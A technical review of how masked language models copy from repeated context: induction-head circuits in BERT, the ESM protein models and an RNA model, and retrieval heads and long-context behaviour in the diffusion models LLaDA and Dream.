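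Attention patterns in BERT need to be tested by intervention, because comparing finished models can miss their importance. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds and found no significant correlation between how closely attention followed grammatical structure and how well the models judged grammar. But when they penalized this attention during training, accuracy on grammar fell from 75% to 62%. A similar penalty on attention from blanks to matching source positions could test whether BERT needs this pattern to learn copying.

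A simpler experiment would remove the high-scoring heads from a trained model. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did this with causal models. It replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with averages, and compared the effect with that of removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The same design could be applied to BERT-base, where 3% is about four heads. Removing them together and measuring the change in log probability at the blank would show whether copying got worse.

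No known study from 2025 or 2026 has done this for BERT, RoBERTa or the newer ModernBERT, though researchers have removed copying heads from large masked models of protein sequences. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces suitable models in Ettin, an open collection of paired masked and causal models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Ettin includes causal models further trained as masked ones, so the same experiment could show whether induction heads survive that training.

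## Copying circuits in protein language models

Large masked language models of proteins copy from repeated passages almost perfectly, using a circuit much like the one in the small diffusion models. Some heads attend at fixed distances and encode a position's surroundings, and a few later heads use this information to find the matching position in the other copy. These models have MLPs and dozens of layers, so the circuit isn't limited to the simplified design that Catruna and Radoi used.

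### Why proteins are a good test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 standard kinds. Most protein language models treat each residue as one token. The main models in this section belong to the ESM family. According to *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026), ESM2 comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters and the newer ESM-C from 300 million to 6 billion. Both learn by masked language modelling. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* describes how ESM training hides a random 15% of each sequence, the same share as in BERT.

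ESM3 is closer to a masked diffusion model. It trains with many mask rates and also learns from data on protein structure and function. It can generate a protein by filling in masks over several steps, and the paper's supplement describes samplers that start with the positions where the model is most certain.

Copying can help protein language models predict sequences because many proteins contain repeats. Errors in DNA replication can duplicate part of a gene, and the two copies then accumulate separate mutations. Delucchi, Schaper and colleagues estimated in *A New Census of Protein Tandem Repeats* (2020) that 50.9% of proteins contain at least one tandem repeat, meaning copies that follow one another along the chain. An older census cited in the review *Tandem Repeats in Proteins* (2015) found internal repeats in about 14% of the proteins then known. The review also notes that the repeated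 units tend to be short and can differ considerably, so a model that copied only from exact matches would miss many of them.

Gains in nats are not comparable between proteins and text because the protein alphabet is so small. A uniform guess among 20 amino acids is right 5% of the time, so perfect copying of a random sequence improves the log probability of each amino acid by only $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats. The small text diffusion models gained more than that from repetition and still gave the correct token a probability well below 1%.

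Finding the source is also harder with a vocabulary of 20 tokens than with one of 50,000, so a protein model has to combine evidence from several neighbours. In 500 random residues, any particular amino acid appears about 25 times, which makes one matching neighbour nearly useless. A match on both immediate neighbours still occurs by chance about once, but the expected number of false matches on two neighbours on each side is only 0.003.

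### Reading the answer from a second copy

Biologists use the probabilities from protein language models to estimate whether a sequence would make a working protein. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, found that repetition can make these estimates misleading. They measured pseudo-perplexity, which comes from hiding the residues one at a time:

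$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sequence with residue $i$ masked. A value of 1 means complete certainty. For a random sequence in which all amino acids are equally common, no model can do better than about 20 on average.

When Kantroo and colleagues appended a second copy to a sequence, ESM2's pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1, even if the sequence was random. A value this low means that copying can rarely have failed. If the model copied perfectly at 90% of positions and guessed uniformly among the 20 amino acids at the rest, its pseudo-perplexity would be $20^{0.1}$, or about 1.35.

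The researchers then masked two positions at once. ESM2 became uncertain again when the second mask covered the equivalent position in the other copy, but not when it was elsewhere. The model therefore depends specifically on the residue at the equivalent position. Replacing that residue with a different amino acid also changed ESM2's prediction, which shows that the model takes its prediction from there.

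These experiments intervene on the input, so they are stronger evidence of copying than BERT's attention maps, but they don't identify the heads responsible.

### Copying against learned expectations

In a natural protein, the model can also predict each residue from the rest of the chain, but copying often overrides this context. When researchers changed the source residue in a natural domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit), ESM2 tended to predict the new residue, even though the original fitted the domain better.

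Tryptophan and cysteine resisted this effect in natural domains. Evolution rarely replaces either one. Cysteines, for instance, often bond with each other and hold a folded protein together, so the rest of the domain can be good evidence that a cysteine belongs at a certain position.

One circuit can produce both outcomes, depending on how strongly the surrounding domain favours the original residue. Suppose the domain gives the original residue a logit lead of $g$ over the changed one, and copying adds $c$ to the logit of the changed residue. The odds of the changed residue over the original are then $e^{c-g}$. If $c$ is 5, the odds favour the changed residue by about 20 to 1 when $g$ is 2, and the original by about 20 to 1 when $g$ is 8. Similarly, a planted word displaced a correct answer in BERT more easily if BERT already gave that word a higher probability.

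Repeats within a protein can mislead biologists who use these scores. A model can give such a protein a high probability because it predicts each copy from the other, even if the sequence would not work well. Kantroo and colleagues found that this distortion persists when the copies are imperfect.

### Short matches and competing sources

Kantroo and colleagues also ran a needle test, in which the repeated passage was only ten residues long and the rest of the sequence was unrelated. ESM2 could use even these short passages, up to a limit of about 1,000 residues. Its training sequences were cut to about that length, so the limit may reflect its training data more than any weakness in how it matches passages.

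When ESM2 could copy from either of two sources, it favored one. An attention head that scores one source 2 units above the other gives it 88% of the attention they share, so a small effect of distance or a slightly better match could largely determine which source the model copies.

### The same objective in other architectures

Masked training alone doesn't produce such strong copying. Kantroo and colleagues compared the transformer ESM2 with two other protein models, the convolutional network CARP and the state-space model LC-PLM. All three learn from the same kind of objective, but only ESM2 relies on attention. Repetition distorted ESM2's scores the most.

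A convolutional layer combines each position with others at fixed distances:

$$y_i = \sum_d K_d\, x_{i+d}.$$

The matrices $K_d$ are the same for every input, but the distance between two copies varies from protein to protein, so the layer can't learn in advance which $d$ corresponds to the source. A deep convolutional network could detect matches at many distances, but it would need some mechanism for each distance. An attention head compares the contents of positions, so one set of weights works at any distance.

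A state-space model processes a sequence in order and summarises it in a state of fixed size. LC-PLM does this in both directions. To copy a residue, the model must have stored it with enough of its surroundings to find it again, before later input determines which residue is needed. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position and can look the residue up later.

This comparison is less controlled than the one between Catruna and Radoi's matched models, because the three protein models differ in more than their architecture. But their results differ in the direction we would expect if attention makes copying easy to learn.

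### Reversed matches in RNA

RNA can be used to test which matches a model learns. It is a chain built from four kinds of base, A, C, G and U. A pairs with U, and C with G. A strand can fold back on itself to form a hairpin, in which two stretches pair in opposite directions. If one stretch is GGAC, the other is its reverse complement, GUCC.

Kantroo and colleagues found that an RNA language model used a reverse complement to predict masked bases, much as ESM2 uses a second copy of a sequence. The RNA model did not use a plain reversal, such as CAGG for GGAC.

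The algebra of the copying circuit shows why this is informative. In a direct repeat, the left neighbour of the blank matches the left neighbour of the source. In a reversed one, it matches the source's right neighbour. With $P$ and $N$ as the OV matrices of the previous-token and next-token heads, the relevant part of the attention score is

$$(P e_{i-1})^\top\, W\, (N e_{j+1}).$$

For a reversed complement, this term has to be large when the two bases pair with each other, and the head's OV circuit has to turn each base into its partner. Plain reversal is, if anything, simpler, because the term has to be large when the bases are the same and the OV circuit only has to copy. However, the model did not perform plain reversal.

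Hairpins are common in RNA, while a plain reversal has no comparable role in folding. The training data probably determine which of the possible matches a model learns. The experiment tests only predictions, so the RNA model may compute the match differently from how this equation describes it.

### Finding the circuit in ESM-3 and ESM-C

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) traced copying to individual components of ESM-3 and ESM-C. They used the open 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM-3, giving it only sequences, and the 600-million-parameter version of ESM-C.

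They masked one residue at a time in three kinds of sequence, each with exactly two copies of a passage:

- **Synthetic repeats** are identical passages of 10 to 30 residues in random sequences of 200. ESM-3 filled in 99.8% of the masked residues correctly and ESM-C 99.9%.
- **Identical repeats** come from natural proteins. Accuracy was 99.0% and 99.4%.
- **Approximate repeats** also come from natural proteins, but up to half of the residues differ between the copies. The masked residue is the same in both copies and stands next to one that differs. Accuracy was 79.0% and 79.7%.

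To check that the models relied on the other copy, the researchers replaced either its residues or those of an equally distant segment on the other side. Only replacing the copy greatly reduced accuracy. This drop was smaller in natural proteins than in random sequences, which suggests that natural proteins contain other clues to the missing residue.

They then looked for the components responsible for copying. For each sequence, they made a counterfactual version by replacing every residue in the unmasked copy with the amino acid most similar to it. If a component matters for copying, replacing its output with its output on the counterfactual should make the correct answer less probable. Testing every component this way would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each replacement from gradients. They averaged gradients from several points between the two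 inputs, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading.

They ranked the attention heads and MLPs by estimated importance, kept the highest-ranked ones, and actually replaced the outputs of all the others. Their measure of success is faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{\bar L_{\text{circuit}}-\bar L_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\bar L_{\text{full}}-\bar L_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average log probability of the correct residue, measured with only the circuit working normally, with nothing working normally, or with the whole model intact. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

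In ESM-3, about 14% of components were enough to reach 85% faithfulness on synthetic and identical repeats, while approximate repeats required about 17% of components. ESM-C needed about 25% for each type of repeat. The circuit for approximate repeats also worked on exact ones, with faithfulness above 100%, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on approximate ones. Tolerating mutations therefore seems to require extra components in addition to a shared set.

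The 17% figure understates the circuit's size because it counts a whole MLP as one component, the same as a single attention head. ESM-3's circuit includes about 46 of its 48 MLPs, but keeping only about 3% of the neurons in those MLPs was enough for a faithfulness of around 80%. ESM-C needed about 7%.

This is good causal evidence that the selected components are together nearly sufficient for copying. It is less direct evidence about any one group of heads, because the researchers removed the components outside the circuit, not the induction heads alone. They also analysed only sequences on which the models did well, so the circuit may not explain the models' failures.

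### The heads

Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search five times on different samples and kept the heads that appeared in at least four of the resulting circuits. They then clustered the heads by how each one attends and what it writes. The same three groups appeared in both models.

| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 149 of 1,152 | 102 of 648 |
| Fixed-offset heads | 99 | 62 |
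| Amino-acid-biased heads | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 |
| Layers before the first induction head | 23 of 48 | 12 of 36 |
| Fixed-offset heads in those layers | 18 | 15 |

Fixed-offset heads attend to the residue a set number of positions to the left or right. Previous-token and next-token heads are the simplest examples. Amino-acid-biased heads attend to certain amino acids, either anywhere in the sequence or only within one part of it.

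The induction heads attend from each copy to the matching positions in the other. The induction score in this study is the average of how much attention a head pays to matching positions and how strongly its output favours the residue it attends to most. Unlike an attention map, it covers copying as well as matching. The mean score was 0.65 for the induction heads in ESM-3 and 0.49 for those in ESM-C, but less than 0.05 for the other two groups.

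Most of the fixed-offset heads come after the first induction heads, so they can't help those heads locate their source. They may serve the later induction heads or other parts of the prediction. Even so, ESM-3 has 18 fixed-offset heads before the first match, far more than the single pair that dominates in the small diffusion models.

### Three stages

In the first stage, the early layers encode each position's surroundings. Fixed-offset heads bring in information about nearby residues, and MLP neurons respond to particular amino acids or to groups with similar chemistry.

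The researchers estimated how strongly each group of components affects the others. In ESM-3, the input had a strong direct effect on the fixed-offset heads but almost none on the induction heads, as we would expect when the query comes from a masked position. In ESM-C, the input affected the induction heads more directly.

On average, the fixed-offset heads affected the MLPs more than twice as strongly as they directly affected the induction heads. So the MLPs may combine information from several neighbours before the induction heads compare positions. The small diffusion models couldn't do this because they had no MLPs. Unlike the weight analysis of those models, these estimates don't show whether the earlier components act on the induction heads' queries, keys or both.

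In the second stage, the induction heads attend from the blank to the source and copy its residue into the blank. Pomerants and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to each component's contribution, to see which residues' scores each component raised. The induction heads, in the middle layers, were the first group to raise the correct residue's score.

In the third stage, later MLPs raise the model's confidence further. These MLPs and the induction heads have the largest direct effect on the answer, while the amino-acid-biased heads contribute a little. The last MLP then lowers the model's confidence in ESM-3, but not in ESM-C.

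#### Neurons that hold copying back

Some neurons in the middle and late layers are more active inside repeated passages than elsewhere. They appear in about the same layers as the induction heads. Surprisingly, many of them make the correct residue less probable.

*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) describes neurons in causal text models that also respond to repetition but are associated with producing it. In Gemma-2B, these neurons are concentrated in the same layers as induction heads.

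One possible reason for the difference is that natural repeats diverge. If a quarter of the residues differ between two copies, a model that gives the copied residue 99.9% probability has an average loss of at least 1.7 nats per residue. Giving it 75% and spreading the rest evenly over the other 19 amino acids reduces the loss to about 1.3 nats. Neurons that reduce confidence inside repeats could therefore improve predictions in general. They would still look harmful in this test, because the researchers only masked residues that were the same in both copies. Masking residues that differ would show whether the same neurons help there.

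Restraint in copying could also matter when a model generates proteins. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* that ESM-3 often produces long runs of a single amino acid. Copying newly generated residues might contribute to these runs, but nobody has traced the runs to induction heads.

### Matching copies that have diverged

To handle approximate repeats, a model has to treat some differences as less important than others. Isoleucine and valine, for example, are chemically similar and often replace each other in evolution. Biologists record these tendencies in substitution matrices, such as the standard BLOSUM62. Many important neurons in ESM-3 and ESM-C respond to groups of amino acids that BLOSUM62 scores as interchangeable.

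The researchers had used BLOSUM62 to make their counterfactuals, which could have favoured neurons associated with chemical similarity or substitution. They therefore repeated the search with counterfactuals that shuffled the other copy instead. The second search recovered 83% of the important neurons and 73.5% of those associated with similarity or substitution.

Similarity fits naturally into the circuit. Suppose a model compares the residues at a set of offsets $d$ around the blank $i$ with those around a possible source $j$, and adds up the results:

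$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_d S(x_{i+d},\, x_{j+d}).$$

An exact-matching circuit makes $S$ large only when the two residues are the same. A more tolerant one also gives some credit to similar residues. Substitution matrices contain scaled versions of

$$S(a,b)=\log\frac{q(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $q(a,b)$ is how often $a$ and $b$ occupy matching positions in related proteins, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are their overall frequencies. With this choice, the sum is the log of how much more probable the two passages are if they are related than if they are unrelated. A softmax over all positions $j$ then gives the probability that each is the true counterpart, if exactly one is, all are equally likely beforehand, and residues vary independently.

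An attention head is thus well suited to the calculation biologists use to compare sequences. The neurons that respond to interchangeable amino acids could supply the values of $S$, but Pomerants and colleagues did not test whether the heads compute this sum.

The models fail mainly when there is little evidence to add up. The table shows accuracy on approximate repeats.

| Model and share of residues that differ | 1–10 residues | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
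|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3, up to 25% | 77% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ESM-3, 25–50% | 45% | 63% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| ESM-C, up to 25% | 75% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| ESM-C, 25–50% | 51% | 65% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Pomerants and colleagues also took identical repeats from natural proteins and gradually replaced residues in the unmasked copy with similar ones, always keeping the residue the model had to copy. The estimated contribution of the induction heads stayed steady or rose at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after 30% to 40% of residues had changed in repeats of 10 residues, about 70% in repeats of 20, and 75% to 80% in repeats of 30.

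These thresholds differ widely, but they all leave about six or seven residues unchanged. The induction heads seem to need a certain amount of matching evidence, whether it is concentrated in a short passage or scattered through a long one. The number is approximate because the samples were small, with 40 proteins for each length, and the replacement residues were similar enough to the originals to provide some evidence themselves.

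### Does the model align whole sequences?

Kantroo and colleagues suggest that ESM2 aligns whole sequences instead of looking for short stretches that match exactly. Part of their evidence is that ESM2 can still use the other copy of a repeated sequence when matching residues alternate with non-matching ones, so that no matching stretch is longer than one residue.

Heads at fixed offsets could explain this without a separate alignment procedure. The score above adds up matches at each offset, and the offsets don't have to be adjacent. Suppose a model compares four residues on each side of a blank. In an alternating sequence, the residues two and four places away on either side match, giving four matches out of eight. An unrelated position in a random sequence has at least four matches only about once in 2,700 cases, so the true source usually stands out.

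ESM2 must compare a wider stretch than the five-token window Catruna and Radoi found. That window would contain only two matching neighbours, and in a sequence of 500 random residues about seven false sources would match equally well. The experiment with gradually changed repeats also implies a wide window in ESM-3 and ESM-C, because otherwise longer repeats would not have tolerated so many more changes. Wide windows are easy to build in a deep model. For example, one head can bring in information from two places to the left, and a later head can carry it three places further, for a total of five.

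Gaps are a better test of whether a model uses full alignment or fixed offsets. Evolution also inserts and deletes residues, which shifts all the residues that follow. A full alignment procedure accounts for these shifts. Fixed offsets are correct on only one side of the gap, and on the other they point to a position next to the true source.

Pomerants and colleagues found that ESM-3 correctly predicted 42.9% of masked residues next to gaps and ESM-C 48.1%, compared with about 79% next to substitutions. We might expect this if the models copy from fixed offsets. When the two sides disagreed, the small diffusion models were nearly tied between them, and a model that often faced such a tie would be right about half the time.

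The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gaps, though, because the repeats with gaps also contained substitutions and may have been more diverged overall, which would lower accuracy for any method. The results also come from ESM-3 and ESM-C, while the alignment claim is about ESM2. An accuracy of 43% is far better than guessing among 20 amino acids, so the models use the other copy to some extent or use other clues.

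On this evidence, the models probably do something like alignment without gaps, sliding one copy along the other and adding up the matches. A cleaner experiment would take two identical copies of a long random sequence, insert a single residue into one of them, and mask residues at increasing distances from the insertion. If the models use fixed offsets, errors should cluster around the insertion, whereas a model that can align across gaps should make few errors anywhere.

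### What carries over to text

Masked training produced the same general circuit in both small text models and large protein models, so large text models are likely to have it too.

The details of copying circuits may differ more between protein and text models. Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, compared four text models with protein models of the same architecture. They split each head's attention into a part that depends on relative position and a part that depends on the content of the token it attends to. In three of the four pairs, including BERT and its protein counterpart, the balance between the two parts varied more across heads, layers and inputs in the protein model. The researchers suggest that the small protein vocabulary may be responsible. A text model can often find a source to copy from using one or two rare words,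 so it may need fewer fixed-offset heads than ESM-3 has.

Approximate matching is the part least likely to carry over unchanged to text. Many protein mutations swap one residue for another and leave the spacing intact, but a paraphrase usually adds, drops and reorders words. That is closer to the insertions and deletions that protein models handle badly.

Causal text models have another way to copy in such cases. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or concepts, alongside ordinary induction heads that copy individual tokens. When they removed the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. The concept heads learn to attend to the ends of words that span several tokens. A masked text model might develop similar heads, but the protein experiments can't show whether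 it would, because their tokens are single residues.

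## Retrieval from context in large diffusion language models

LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion) are large masked diffusion models that readily take answers from passages in the prompt. Both have heads that attend to an answer in the prompt while the model writes it. It is unknown whether these heads form a two-sided copying circuit, because most of the research records attention, and no known study has removed the heads to see how the models' performance changes.

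### Trained from scratch or converted

LLaDA was trained from scratch, so any copying heads it has must have formed during diffusion training. Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5-7B, a causal model, and trained further on masked text, so its copying heads may be left over from Qwen.

Dream's internal representations still resemble Qwen's. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) measured how similar the residual stream is from one layer to another, and found almost the same pattern in Dream and Qwen. LLaDA's pattern was very different from that of Llama 3.1, a causal model with nearly the same architecture. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) also finds a strong recency bias at every depth in Dream, as in Qwen, but very little in LLaDA's early layers.

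Conversion changes some circuits. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared the 1,000 most influential connections between components in Dream and Qwen. On a task that requires choosing between names mentioned earlier in a sentence, their reported overlap implies that the models shared about 320 of these connections. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of others left it at 92%. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning a whole expression, the models shared only about 16. A copying head in Dream could therefore be inherited, rebuilt or new. Kong and colleagues did not examine models trained from scratch.

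### Attention floating

Many heads in causal models put much of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, looked for sinks by averaging the attention each position receives over all heads in a layer. In Llama and Qwen, the first token received a very large share across the layers. In LLaDA and Dream, the positions with the most attention received a smaller share, and they changed from layer to layer and from one denoising step to the next. In one example, these positions in the first layer moved from around 17 to 34 after step 14, and to 46 after step 26.

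Some of this movement may come from the order in which the model fills in text. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) finds that LLaDA mostly works from left to right, although it is free to use another order. The boundary between finished text and masks therefore moves to the right too, and attention may move with it.

The tokens at these floating positions are rarely words that would be useful to copy as an answer. About 61% are line breaks, 29% are end-of-text markers, and only 2% are mask tokens. In this respect the pattern resembles BERT's attention to its separator token. According to Conzelmann and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2026), reported that diffusion models have sinks but depend on them far less than causal models do.

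Dai and colleagues also examined why the floating positions attract attention. The attention score is the query's length times the key's length times the cosine of the angle between them. In the middle layers, both length and direction favoured the floating positions. After about layer 20, only direction did, and the scores of other positions rose. They concluded that attention follows the structure of the text in shallow layers and its content in deep ones.

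### Retrieval heads and induction heads

To test this idea, Dai and colleagues gave each head a retrieval score, which measures how often the answer's tokens in the prompt were among those the head attended to most while the model generated the answer. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers. ESM-3's induction heads also start about halfway through the network, and the candidate induction heads in BERT are in its last three layers. The location is therefore consistent with a copying circuit, but also with most other ways of using content.

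A retrieval score measures only whether a head attends to the answer, not whether it matched the context or copied the token, so a high score doesn't show that the head is an induction head.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Marlow kept the ledger in Ghent" and then the question "Where did Marlow keep the ledger?", followed by a blank. "Ghent" follows "in", while the blank follows a question mark. Matching adjacent words can't connect the two, so a head that attends to "Ghent" must find it another way, perhaps by meaning.

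The same head can still qualify as both a retrieval head and an induction head. Once any one word of the answer "Ghent harbour office" is in place, the model can copy the rest by matching neighbours. A retrieval score averaged over the whole answer will therefore pick up ordinary induction heads. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that heads with high retrieval scores tend to have high induction scores in causal models. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) finds, also in causal models, that the heads that retrieve change from one generated token to the next. We would expect this if some heads find the start of an answer and others continue it. In a diffusion model, the active heads might also change between denoising steps, as more of the blank's neighbours become visible.

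*HeadMem* turned off 16 retrieval heads in each of two causal models and compared the damage with that from turning off each of 23 random sets of 16 heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, losing the retrieval heads did more harm than losing any of the random sets, and in Llama-3.1-8B it did more harm than 20 of the 23. Dai and colleagues report no such ablation for LLaDA and Dream, so they don't show that these diffusion models need the heads that score highly.

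### What the models gain from retrieved passages

Dai and colleagues tested four models on five sets of factual questions, with and without passages that a search system retrieved for each question. The table shows the average of accuracy and F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (causal) | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
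| Qwen (causal) | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Dream (diffusion) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 |

The researchers describe attention floating as a mechanistic explanation for the diffusion models' larger gains. Their experiments don't establish this, because they did not change the attention pattern and measure the effect on the gains. The models also differ in other ways that could produce the larger gains.

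Part of the difference in how much the models gained from the passages comes from their scores without them, since a model that answers fewer questions correctly on its own has more room to improve. LLaDA gained 18.3 points more than Llama, of which 6.4 come from its lower score without passages and 11.9 from its higher score with them. Dream gained 3.6 points more than Qwen, and its lower score without passages accounts for more than half of that.

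LLaDA and Llama also differ in their training data, and LLaDA may have been trained more on answering questions from a passage. Dream and Qwen are a closer match because Dream started from Qwen's weights. Dream has floating attention and Qwen doesn't, yet Dream scores only 1.7 points higher when given passages, and its additional training could account for that. If floating attention were very valuable by itself, we would expect a larger difference.

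LLaDA's lead may also come partly from the form of its answers. On Natural Questions, one of the five datasets, LLaDA with passages beat Llama by 19 points in accuracy but only 9 in F1. The scores suggest that accuracy requires the complete answer and nothing else. If so, Llama often produced the right words in a form that was marked wrong. On another dataset, T-REx, adding passages lowered Llama's F1 from 34.0 to 28.6, which is hard to explain by a failure to find the answer alone.

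Dai and colleagues' stress tests are less affected by these problems because they compare each model with itself. As the researchers added irrelevant passages around one useful passage, the diffusion models lost less accuracy than the causal models. Moving the useful passage also affected the diffusion models less, while the causal models did best when it was near the beginning or end. The diffusion models therefore seem to use context more robustly, but the tests can't establish whether this is due to attention in both directions, training data or something else.

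To trace the cause, the researchers multiplied the attention maps of successive layers, which gives a rough estimate of how information flows through the model. When they moved the useful passage, the strongest flow moved with it in LLaDA and Dream but stayed on the first token in Llama and Qwen.

This method probably understates how much the causal models use the passages, since a head that attends mostly to a default token may move almost no information from that token. Llama and Qwen answer many more questions correctly with the passages than without them, so they must be using information from the passages.

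*Mask Tokens as Prophet* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Its method is meant to make LLaDA faster by discarding most of the prompt's stored keys and values. Each head keeps only those of the prompt tokens that receive the most attention from the masks. With 256 tokens kept, less than 5% of the total, LLaDA retained 94% of its performance on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs. The tokens that the masks attend to most therefore contain most of what LLaDA needs from a long prompt.

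The query at a blank must do the same in a copying circuit, but a head that searched by meaning would also pass this test. The method saves space by keeping fewer tokens in the intermediate layers, where Dai and colleagues found many retrieval heads. These results are compatible, since a head that attends narrowly to an answer can work with few tokens.

### Retrieval beyond the training length

LLaDA was trained on texts about 4,000 tokens long. *LongLLaDA* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) used needle tests, in which a model has to find a short fact hidden in a long text. LLaDA found the fact every time in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer texts, up to 24,000 tokens, it could still find facts within roughly the last 4,000 tokens. Llama 3, which was trained on texts twice as long, found the fact every time in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but in longer texts it failed wherever the fact was.

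LLaDA's scores on RULER, a broader benchmark, fit this description. On its needle tasks, the base model scored 99.7% at a context length of 4,000 tokens, 53.8% at 8,000 and 22.0% at 16,000. A model that could use only the last 4,000 tokens would score about 100%, 50% and 25% if the facts were spread evenly through the text.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the way the models represent position. Both use rotary position embedding, which rotates each pair of dimensions in a query or key by an angle proportional to its position. A pair that rotates at rate $\omega$ contributes

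$$a\cos\big(\omega(i-j)\big)+b\sin\big(\omega(i-j)\big)$$

to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on what the query and key contain. Position enters only through the distance $i-j$. Some pairs rotate quickly and separate nearby distances, while others rotate slowly and separate distant ones.

In training on texts of $T$ tokens, a causal model encounters distances from 0 to $T-1$, while LLaDA, which attends in both directions, encounters distances from $-(T-1)$ to $T-1$. The sine has opposite values for opposite distances, so LLaDA's training covers more of the sine values that can occur in longer texts. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why its output stays stable on those texts. The cosine has the same value in both directions and carries most of the information about how far away a token is, so attending both ways does not extend the range over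 which LLaDA can retrieve.

They support this account with plots of queries and keys from the last layer. In Llama 3, those from positions within the training length cluster separately from those beyond it, but in LLaDA they don't. A more convincing test slows the rotation of the pairs, so that a long distance produces angles the model was already trained on at shorter distances. The rotation rates depend on a base number, 500,000 in LLaDA, which Liu and colleagues multiplied by a factor $\lambda$.

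About half of LLaDA's pairs complete a full turn within the training length. For the slowest of these to take $t$ tokens to complete its turn, the factor has to be about

$$\lambda=\frac{(t/2\pi)^2}{500{,}000}.$$

Rounded up, this gives a factor of 4 for 8,000 tokens, 14 for 16,000 and 31 for 24,000. With factors of 4 and 14, LLaDA found nearly all facts in texts of the intended length, without further training. With a factor of 31, it began to miss facts in the middle of the text, and a factor of 55, meant for 32,000 tokens, did not extend its range further.

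LLaDA's weights thus already supported retrieval over these distances, but unfamiliar angles had been interfering with it. In a two-sided copying circuit, this problem would mainly affect the later stage, because an induction head has to attend across the whole distance to the source, while neighbour heads attend only one or two positions away regardless of text length. Unfamiliar angles could lower the induction head's attention to the source even when the surrounding words match perfectly.

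Retrieval also depended on the number of denoising steps. When LLaDA generated its answer in 1 or 4 steps, it retrieved nothing from texts longer than 8,000 tokens. With 8 or 16 steps, it could retrieve from the last quarter of a 16,000-token text. More steps would help a copying circuit, which can use the first words of an answer to find the rest, but they also help with other kinds of writing.

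LLaDA does less well when it has to combine information from many places. On RULER's aggregation tasks with 4,000 tokens of context, it scored 65.2%, compared with 98.1% for Llama 3. One of these tasks, tracing a variable through a chain of assignments, takes several lookups in a row, so small copying errors would add up. But the score also covers finding the most common words in a text, which is closer to counting. LLaDA scored higher than Llama 3 at answering questions about passages, with 82.5% compared with 67.5%. This agrees with the results of Dai and colleagues, and the models' different training data complicates the comparison in the same way.

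A model can also attend to an answer but fail to retrieve it. Ge, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined attention in LLaDA and DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code, while the models searched for a passphrase in a 32,000-token text. The first head in the last layer of each model put significant attention on the passphrase. Yet both models' accuracy on retrieval tasks fell by more than 50% once texts exceeded 16,000 tokens. The head may output nothing useful when it attends to the passphrase. The attention map may also exaggerate the attention there, because each point shows the highest value in a 400-by-400 block of positions.

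Further training can extend the range much more than adjusting the rotation alone. *UltraLLaDA* (2025) uses both to reach 128,000 tokens. It would be useful to know whether that training creates new retrieval heads or adapts existing ones to longer distances.

### What LLaDA's early layers contain

A copying circuit needs heads that write neighbour tags before the induction heads can use them, and LLaDA's early layers at first look like an unlikely place for such heads. Conzelmann and colleagues found that the residual stream barely seems to change in these layers, and at some layers is nearly identical to what it is more than 15 layers away, which they call layer collapse. Throughout the first half of the network, one dimension of the residual stream has an extremely large value at every position, up to five times as large as the next-largest outlier.

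Such an outlier can hide changes in the rest of the vector. Suppose the outlier has a value of 5 and the rest of the vector has a length of 1. Even if the rest turned at right angles between two layers, the cosine similarity of the full vectors would still be 25/26, or about 0.96. Neighbour tags could therefore appear without changing the measured similarity much.

Setting the outlier to zero in the calculation made LLaDA's layers look less alike, though still more alike than Llama's. LLaDA's early layers also tolerate pruning better than its late ones. When half of the weights were removed, taking more from early layers improved LLaDA's results by 8.4% compared with taking more from late layers, but made Llama's 8.4% worse. LLaDA's early layers could still contain important neighbour heads. In the small diffusion models, one head on each side had most of the effect, and a pruning method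 that spares the most important weights could leave such heads largely intact.

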